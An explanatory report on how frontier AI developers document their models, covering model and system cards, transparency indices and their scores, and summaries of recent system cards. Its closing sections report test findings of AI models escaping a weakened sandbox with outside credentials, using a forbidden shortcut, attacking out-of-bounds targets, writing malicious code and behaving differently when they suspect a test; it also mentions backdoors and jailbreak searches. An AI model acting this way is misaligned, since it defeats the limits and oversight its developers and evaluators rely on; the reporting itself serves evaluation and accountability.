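# How frontier AI developers in different countries document their models

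## What developers publish, and who reads it

Frontier AI developers are the companies and institutes that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. When they release a model, they usually publish a description of it, which can range from a short web page to a document of well over a hundred pages. These documents are outsiders' main source of information on how the developer built the model, how well it works and what harm it could do. Their contents differ greatly between developers and between countries, partly because until recently no law prescribed them. One developer may describe its training methods in detail and leave out the dangers, while another does the reverse.

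### How developers make a model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers and data workers start building a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by collecting text, largely from the internet. They then clean the text, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine its output. This process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. Pretraining is often the stage that needs the most computing power and data, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Developers call the total number of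 arithmetic operations training compute and count it in FLOP (floating-point operations).

In post-training the developer turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The resulting weights are stored in a set of files. Anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run the model or train it further.

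Very few developers fully disclose how they train their models. Full disclosure would cover the training texts and their proportions, the number and arrangement of the weights, the settings of the training algorithm, the chips and compute, and the human feedback from post-training.

### The documents

A technical report is a developer's paper on how it built a model and how the model performs. The format comes from the academic research paper, and it is mainly useful to other engineers who want to know what worked.

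The model card has a more exact origin. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages to go with every released model, so that people choosing a model could tell what it was fit for. They were worried about errors that fall on some groups more than others. Commercial face-recognition systems, for example, had failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and the problem surfaced only after the systems were in use. Their card has nine sections:

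- Model details: developer, date, version, type, licence and contact
- Intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- Factors that could change performance, such as demographic groups, camera type or lighting
- Metrics, and the reasons for choosing them
- Evaluation data
- Training data
- Quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations of groups
- Ethical considerations
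- Caveats and recommendations

Model cards were weak on training data from the start. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that the data might be proprietary, and in that case asked only for basic details, such as how different groups are represented in it. One of their two sample cards, for a classifier that scores the toxicity of online comments, lists its training data as proprietary. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

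Model cards have since become routine. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, report that the sharing platform Hugging Face hosts over two million models, most of them with some documentation. The cards' coverage is uneven. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, examined ten cards, and all ten had information on the quality of the data, training process or results. Six had a risk assessment, and none explained how the developer protected the model against outside attack. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in a larger sample of 100 cards. Over 90% covered architecture, metrics and compute, but only about 20% covered interpretability, or how to make sense of the model's inner workings. More widely used models do not seem to be better documented. In the regressions of *Current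 Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in documentation depth, and the developer's identity was a much better predictor.

A system card covers more than the model. Meta introduced the idea in February 2022, in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*, for products such as its ranking and recommendation services. The accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), described a system card as an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data. Frontier developers now use the term for a release document on a deployed model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Those safeguards include measures outside the weights, such as usage rules and monitoring for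 abuse. Readers use a system card to learn what could go wrong with the product and what the developer did about it before release.

A safety framework applies to the company as a whole. In it, the developer commits in advance to rules such as putting certain protections in place before release if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Readers can look in a particular model's system card for evidence that the company kept its commitments.

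A training-data summary describes the data a model learned from without including the data itself. An established form for a single dataset is the data card, which *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) defines as summary statistics and key information, including how and why someone collected the data. Developers have a motive to keep these summaries vague. Text from the internet can contain copyrighted works and personal details, and anyone can search for them once a developer publishes the dataset. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) lists this among the legal risks of releasing data, since the use of such material is harder to prove when the data stays closed.

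### What the documents cover, and for whom

Comparing these documents by content is more useful than comparing them by title, because one company's technical report may contain what another puts in its system card. Three useful categories are how the developer trained the model, how it evaluated the model, and what it did about risk. Some material fits more than one category. For example, a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is an evaluation, but the score is of limited use to an outsider who doesn't know what the developer did in response.

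A hypothetical company, Halden, releases a model called Tern. Its technical report gives the number of weights, the sources of all 12 trillion training tokens, the algorithm's settings, the chips and the total compute. It also includes scores on twenty benchmarks, with the exact prompts for about half. Halden publishes nothing on whether Tern could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, and nothing on safeguards. A grader who marks each kind of content out of ten might give Halden nine for training, six for evaluation and zero for risk, for an average of five. A rival that publishes a detailed system card but keeps its training process secret could get zero, six and nine, which also averages five.

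It also matters who receives the information. The public is the widest and most varied audience. Mitchell and colleagues had in mind software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that no single report can serve everyone, since benchmark results may help a researcher or a customer but are unlikely to mean much to an investor. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.) Regulators are a second audience, and the law can entitle them to material that a company withholds from everyone else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours a "trust but verify" approach, which draws on developers' knowledge of their own technology but lets others validate their claims. Evaluators chosen by the developer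 are a third audience. A company can be frank with them while telling the public almost nothing, and they often get early access to a model under terms that limit what they may publish.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The best-known change in disclosure happened inside one company, OpenAI, between 2020 and 2023. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented GPT-3 in the manner of an academic paper. They named five datasets, gave the size of each and how often they drew on it, and explained how they had filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to 570 gigabytes. A reader can even redo their estimate of training compute. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights triples that, which makes six operations per weight per token. With 174.6 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the total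 is

6 × (174.6 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

They also admitted a mistake. They had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, since a model that has seen the questions may score too well, but a bug made the filter miss long documents such as books. Retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the remaining overlap and left out results for several benchmarks that were almost entirely in the training data.

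In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, that it was trained on both public and licensed data, and that post-training included RLHF. OpenAI stated that the report contained no further details about architecture, hardware, compute, dataset construction or training method.

| | Brown and colleagues on GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI on GPT-4, 2023 |
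|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Layers | 96 | Withheld |
| Training data | Five datasets, with sizes and proportions | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Chips | V100 processors in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Withheld |
| Work on risk | A section on misuse, bias and energy use | A system card, with tests by more than 50 outside experts |

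One graph illustrates the new approach. To show that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, OpenAI plotted performance against training compute. But it set GPT-4's compute to 1 on the axis, so readers could see how well the curve fit without learning how much compute GPT-4 had used.

With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing details about training but published far more about risk than it had for GPT-3. The system card compares an early version of GPT-4, with few safeguards, to the released version. It covers weapons, privacy and cybersecurity, among other topics. It also describes a preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which found that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

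OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding the details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without ranking them. Kahn (2023) reports in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said the secrecy was primarily about competition, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. When The Verge asked Sutskever, who had co-written the GPT-3 paper, about OpenAI's earlier openness, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

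The safety argument has some force where details would help a reckless actor build a dangerous model. It is harder to apply to details such as the share of licensed text in the dataset, and a rule against disclosing any details protects a commercial lead just as well. OpenAI did promise to give more technical information to third parties it selected, rather than to the public, and these parties would advise it on how to weigh safety and commercial concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

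### Transparency, openness and verifiability

Transparency, openness and verifiability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency means providing information about a model, such as the compute figure for GPT-3. Openness means giving access to its weights, code or data. Verifiability is the ability to check a claim. Brundage, Avin and colleagues, several of them then at OpenAI, defined a verifiable claim in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. They compared AI with aviation, where passengers rely on laws, norms and institutions, and would be unwise to rely on an airline manufacturer's publicity.

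The GPT-3 paper was transparent, but OpenAI did not release the weights with it, and readers could verify only some of its claims. They could check the arithmetic behind the compute figure but had to trust the reported number of tokens. No outsider could have found the filtering bug without the training data.

Developers also commonly release a model's weights while disclosing little about how they trained it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) observe in *OPEN-1B* that the developers of open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek withhold varying amounts of their data and methods. Anyone can download, run and modify these models, and the developer cannot take back a downloaded copy, but users still cannot tell which preferences the model acquired in training.

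Even a developer that releases the weights, data, code and full recipe has not proved that the recipe produced the weights, because rounding prevents others from repeating the training exactly. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, and over a long training run these small differences lead to different weights. Even an honest developer's recipe will therefore fail to reproduce the released model exactly, so a mismatch does not show that a developer used undisclosed data. Existing checks give only probabilities, and Donaghy and colleagues argue that they could miss a backdoor,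 a hidden behaviour that someone can plant with a few training examples.

Their company, Gensyn, avoided this problem by making every machine do the arithmetic in one fixed order. Outsiders can replay any single step of the training on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit, and many people together could check the whole run. The model has 1.61 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, so the demonstration is far below frontier scale. A successful audit would also establish only how the model was made, and an accurately documented model can still be dangerous.

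Claims about safeguards or internal testing need a different kind of check, which can be done without releasing anything to the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The public then relies on the auditor's word instead of the developer's. How much this helps depends on the auditor's independence, and developers can currently substantially influence when assessments happen, what they cover, and whether anyone gets to read them.

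## Scoring disclosure: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Checking whether a developer has published a given piece of information is much easier than checking whether its claims are true, which is slow and often requires private access. Since 2023, a group of academic researchers led from Stanford University has done the easier check for the makers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company a score out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the third and latest edition, published in December 2025, which covers 13 companies.

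### How the index works

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question about what a company has disclosed, and a yes earns one point. The questions come in three groups:

- Upstream (34 indicators): what went into the model, including data sources, the pay of data workers, compute, energy and cost
- Model (30 indicators): the model's design, access to it, tests of its capabilities and risks, safeguards, and the release process
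- Downstream (36 indicators): how people use the model and what the company does after release, such as enforcing its usage rules, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers

All indicators count equally, so a company gets as many points for naming the owner of its computers as for publishing the results of its risk tests.

In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to each write a report on their flagship model, answering all 100 questions. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

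The team then researched six companies it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Its members searched company websites, papers, model cards and code repositories, and a Chinese speaker read the Chinese documents. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 also searched the same kinds of sources.

Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator, which came to 1,300 pairs of scores. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. This level of agreement shows that the criteria are clear enough for two people to apply consistently, but not that the companies' statements are accurate.

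All 13 companies then received their scores and had a week to send a first response. On average they clarified or corrected their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the average final score. AI21 Labs gained 19 points at this stage.

### Scoring DeepSeek on data and compute

The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives the reason for each of the company's scores. The scores are for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by further training an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

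One indicator gives developers a point for stating the size of their training data in a suitable unit, such as tokens, to one significant figure. DeepSeek had reported 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. A later paper described 800,000 examples, averaging 5,000 tokens each, for the step from V3 to R1. These add only 4 billion tokens, and the scorers judged the combined information precise enough to earn the point.

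Another indicator requires the developer to disclose the total compute used in the final training run, normally in FLOP, and explain how it measured that total. DeepSeek gave no total, but it reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or roughly 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. If each chip averaged 300 trillion operations per second, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 600 trillion it would be twice that. The scorers gave DeepSeek a 0 because readers can estimate the compute only by assuming a speed.

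A developer can score 0 on an indicator whether it disclosed some information or none. DeepSeek got a 0 for compute, although it had published chip-hours, and a 0 for energy use, on which it had published nothing. The chip-hours also helped it earn a point on another indicator, the duration of training.

### The scores

The average score was 40.69. The totals below come from Wan and colleagues and from the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

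| Company | Headquarters | Model | Open weights | Author of report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | US | Granite 3.3 | Yes | Company | 95 |
| Writer | US | Palmyra X5 | No | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude 4 | No | Index team | 46 |
| Google | US | Gemini 2.5 | No | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | US | Nova Premier | No | Company | 39 |
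| OpenAI | US | o3 | No | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | US | Llama 4 | Yes | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3 | Yes | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | No | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | US | Midjourney V7 | No | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | US | Grok 3 | No | Index team | 14 |

The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM may also have less to protect than a frontier developer. It put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, while the models that probably used the most compute come from the companies that disclose the least about their compute. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly every question,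 but it is weaker evidence of how much OpenAI or Google would lose by being as open.

Companies disclosed least about upstream matters, averaging 9.2 points out of 34, and Midjourney and Mistral scored zero. The weakest area was the properties of the training data, meaning its size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders can inspect or recreate it. Companies averaged 15% in this area, and eight scored zero. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

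Some companies gave reasons for not disclosing information. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 indicators. Google argued that competitors could combine compute figures with other details to learn its methods, and that disclosures about training data could help someone poison it.

Every company except Midjourney published some results from capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the share of test material that was also in the training data, although OpenAI had measured it for GPT-3.

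Companies disclosed even less about risk. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also published evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

Companies with similar totals can disclose very different things. The next table gives the share of available points that six companies earned in four areas.

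| | Compute | Model information | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 75% | 20% | 20% | 32 |
| Meta | 22% | 75% | 20% | 0% | 31 |
| Alibaba | 11% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 26 |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 18 |

OpenAI's and DeepSeek's scores are only three points apart. But OpenAI earned no points for describing its model's design or compute and did well on risks and safeguards, while DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern.

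### Writing one's own report

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that the team researched averaged 25. One explanation is that a company can include previously unpublished information in its report, such as how it organises its staff. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point.

The companies that declined may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on inherently public things, such as downloadable weights or a change log, which the team could have found without help. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The gap is smaller than in the full scores, which suggests that both explanations are partly right, although six indicators are a small sample.

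Searches also miss published information. The AI agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the human researchers found information that the agent had missed on 8. The final reports combined both sets of findings, but information that neither found would still have counted as undisclosed unless the company pointed it out.

The advantage of self-reporting is also uneven. Without IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the self-reporting companies average only 36.5. Anthropic, which did not write a report but corresponded extensively with the team about its scores, outscored the other four self-reporting companies. The extra points reflect real disclosure, because the answers become public, but they also depend on a company's willingness to spend weeks on a questionnaire.

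### Countries and open weights

The nine US companies averaged 43 and the other four 35.5, but without IBM the US average drops to 36.5. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the only Chinese companies in the index, averaged 29. They received the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators, and DeepSeek scored higher overall mostly because of its papers on training. Two other Chinese companies, Baidu and 01.AI, declined to take part, and a third, Zhipu AI, did not reply.

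Neither Chinese company wrote its own report, so the fairest comparison is with the three US companies that didn't either. Those companies, Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI, average 24.7, slightly less than the Chinese pair. Five companies are too few to show that Chinese developers are more open, but the apparent national gap depends on which companies took part. Wan and colleagues also warn that their indicators may reflect Western assumptions. One covers coordination with government after release, which may take a different form in China.

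The results for open-weight developers are just as mixed. The five of them averaged 50, against 35 for the eight companies with closed models. However, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known, averaged 30. Releasing the weights earns only one point directly, and Writer came second overall with a closed model. (Other measures grade how open a release is, rather than how much the company discloses.)

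### Did disclosure really fall?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The two scores are not fully comparable, because the questions, the companies and the way of gathering information all changed. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, presents the drop as companies becoming less transparent.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition. For 2025, the team kept only 9 of them unchanged, altered 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Many indicators became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other indicators became easier. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources, and they can earn some points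 by explaining that a supplier holds the missing information. The net effect on scores is hard to know without scoring the old disclosures against the new indicators.

The change of companies is easier to examine. Nine companies were in both editions:

| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | +31 |
| Writer | +16 |
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | A fall of less than 10 |
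| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

The average change is between −5.2 and −6.1 points, depending on the exact figure for AI21 Labs. This accounts for about a third of the headline fall, and the rest comes from changes in which companies were scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, whereas the five companies that left had averaged a little over 60 in 2024.

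Reporting also changed, as all nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024 but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Among the seven that did so in both years, the average score fell by less than 2 points. IBM's score did much to keep that drop small, and five of the seven lost points.

Some companies now disclose less than they used to. AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips and named their type, but for Llama 4 it gave the type and total hours without the number of chips. Mistral's case is more complicated because its 2024 flagship model was open-weight and its 2025 flagship was closed.

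The average score of the six companies in all three editions rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, despite the stricter questions. The evidence still supports a real decline since 2024 at several large developers, most clearly Meta, but not a 17-point fall across the industry.

### Other measures, other rankings

Giving every indicator the same weight is a choice, and other weights can change the ranking even when companies disclose nothing more. Suppose a grader averages each company's results on compute and model information into a training score, and its results on risks and safeguards into a safety score. OpenAI then gets 0 for training and 70 for safety, and DeepSeek gets about 60 and 20. DeepSeek leads by 50 to 18 if training counts for three-quarters of the total, and OpenAI leads by 53 to 30 if safety does.

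*AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, weights safety heavily. Safety evaluations make up 25% of its score, and critical risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and dangers to children, make up another 20%. Training hardware counts for at most 2% and energy use for 1%. xAI scores close to 80% on this scale, among the best, even though it tied for last in the Stanford index with a score of 14.

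The weights alone cannot explain this. In the Stanford index xAI scored 0% on both risks and safeguards, so giving those areas more weight would have left it at the bottom. Part of the explanation is probably that the two assessments cover different models. Stanford's team scored Grok 3, whereas the *Atlas* review of frontier documentation covers the later Grok 4.1, whose documents concentrate on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses.

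The criteria also differ. In the *Atlas*, three language models read what an automated search has found and vote on whether each topic is detailed, only mentioned or absent. The Stanford indicators often require more specific information, such as the code and prompts for a risk test. They also cover topics the *Atlas* omits, including data workers' pay, the cost of development and how many people use the model.

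The automated method costs less than six cents per model, so it could track hundreds of models as their documents change, but its results need checking. When Wan and colleagues used an AI agent, it sometimes returned material that only looked relevant, and experts had to sort it out. The *Atlas* also describes its framework inconsistently, listing 23 subsections in the text and 36 in the table. Its figure for xAI is best read as a rough sign that the company's newer documents address many safety topics, not as evidence that the information is reliable.

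A third approach relies on expert judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers safety practices in six areas, including information sharing. Its fourth edition came out in July and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts reviewed public documents and the companies' survey answers, then graded the companies without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

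| Company | Country | Information sharing | Overall score (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | B− | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US | B− | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | US | D | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | China | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | China | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | D− | 0.33 |

Grades for information sharing overlap across countries. Three US companies are well ahead, but xAI, also a US company, has the same grade as China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud. France's Mistral has the same grade as China's DeepSeek.

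They also measure different things from the Stanford index. None of the ten indicators for information sharing concerns training data, compute or architecture, so a company gains nothing here by disclosing them. Two are about published documents: the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives) and a specification of how the model should behave. Anthropic was the only company to publish both. Others are about reporting serious incidents, signing voluntary commitments, engaging with proposed laws and answering the institute's own survey. One is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. DeepSeek, which came third on compute in the Stanford index, shares the lowest grade here.

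Some of these indicators may suit Western companies better. Two of them concern reporting to the G7, which China does not belong to, and signing the European Union's code of practice. China also relies more on binding rules, under which companies register algorithms and undergo security assessments. A Chinese developer may therefore give its regulator information that it does not publish. The Future of Life Institute supplied its reviewers with a summary of these rules so that they could take them into account. Even so, the low grades are better evidence of what the public can see than of what Chinese regulators know. (A separate count of safety disclosures covers many more Chinese releases.)

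Even when companies publish safety results, readers may be unable to compare them. Stanford HAI checked which results the developers of seven prominent models reported on nine well-known capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsibility benchmarks, which cover matters such as bias, factual accuracy and resistance to misuse. Developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability results but only 5 of 63 safety and responsibility results. Three of the five were for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one was for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and one was for Mistral 3 Large. They reported none for Google's Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Grok 4.1.

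Companies with these gaps may still have tested their models for safety, since developers also run internal evaluations and hire people to attack their models. But they rarely report results on a shared set of safety tests. Customers can compare several models' scores in mathematics or programming, but for safety they usually have to read each company's account of tests it designed itself.

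## The long system cards of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more test results on risk than most of their competitors, mainly in system cards, which have become very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, is 319 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards from several developers, which total about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. The online version of the project, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, now has 28 cards and lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words.

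The extra length has not made models easier to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that companies often test different things, so two releases can both have long tables of results but few tests in common. Even on a shared benchmark, one developer may give its model more time to reason or use only some of the tasks. Many scores are also close to the maximum, where a small lead means little. Companies have good reason to replace tests that no longer measure the abilities and risks they care about, but each replacement makes new models harder to compare with earlier ones.

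### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September. Its section on data and training is only a few sentences long. OpenAI trained Astra on "diverse datasets", filtered them partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before it answers. The section doesn't give the number of weights, the dataset size or the training compute. Elsewhere, the card does give a compute figure for one part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), which took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours in Nvidia A100 equivalents.

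OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains most of the headline capability scores, such as 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The card covers capabilities more closely related to safety, including health advice and factual accuracy. OpenAI corrected the health scores on 22 September after finding a misconfigured test. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication, because several figures had the wrong model's name on them. Anyone quoting a card should therefore note the version's date.

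The dangerous-capability evaluations follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets two thresholds, High and Critical. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. To test this, OpenAI had it attack a widely used browser while experts supervised without giving hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for a version that lacked some protections, and after 12 more hours it had one for the official release. The card also reports that Irregular, an outside security lab, ran its own tests and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so the evidence is mixed.

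OpenAI also warned that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

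The card also covers alignment, or whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had another model look for misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none.

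The outside testers' findings were less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, simulated a hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets, for example by writing malicious code for an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found to be substantial evidence in either direction.

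OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier also looks for biology and cybersecurity topics and passes suspicious messages to a slower model, which can block the answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

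OpenAI drew on a longer internal report about these safeguards when it decided to release Astra. An internal safety group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. The public summary omits the details that could help attackers.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's newest card describes one model with two sets of safeguards. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, Fable has strong protections in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

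Anthropic discloses about as little about training as OpenAI does. The article *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of weights, the architecture, and the training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful change in the training section. Anthropic also earned no points for compute in the Stanford index.

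In Anthropic's cybersecurity testing, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This result can't be compared with Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, because finding a flaw is a different task from exploiting a known one.

The biology evidence includes an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 to work on research scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second biology threshold, CB-2.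 Mowshowitz agrees but objects that Anthropic did not make clear what result would have crossed it.

Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's conclusion about whether its models are speeding up its AI research enough to cross a threshold for autonomy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a newer internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. METR's report was public, so readers could check Anthropic's judgement against evidence from outside the card.

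Anthropic tested its models' alignment in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, the new models also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release, and Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

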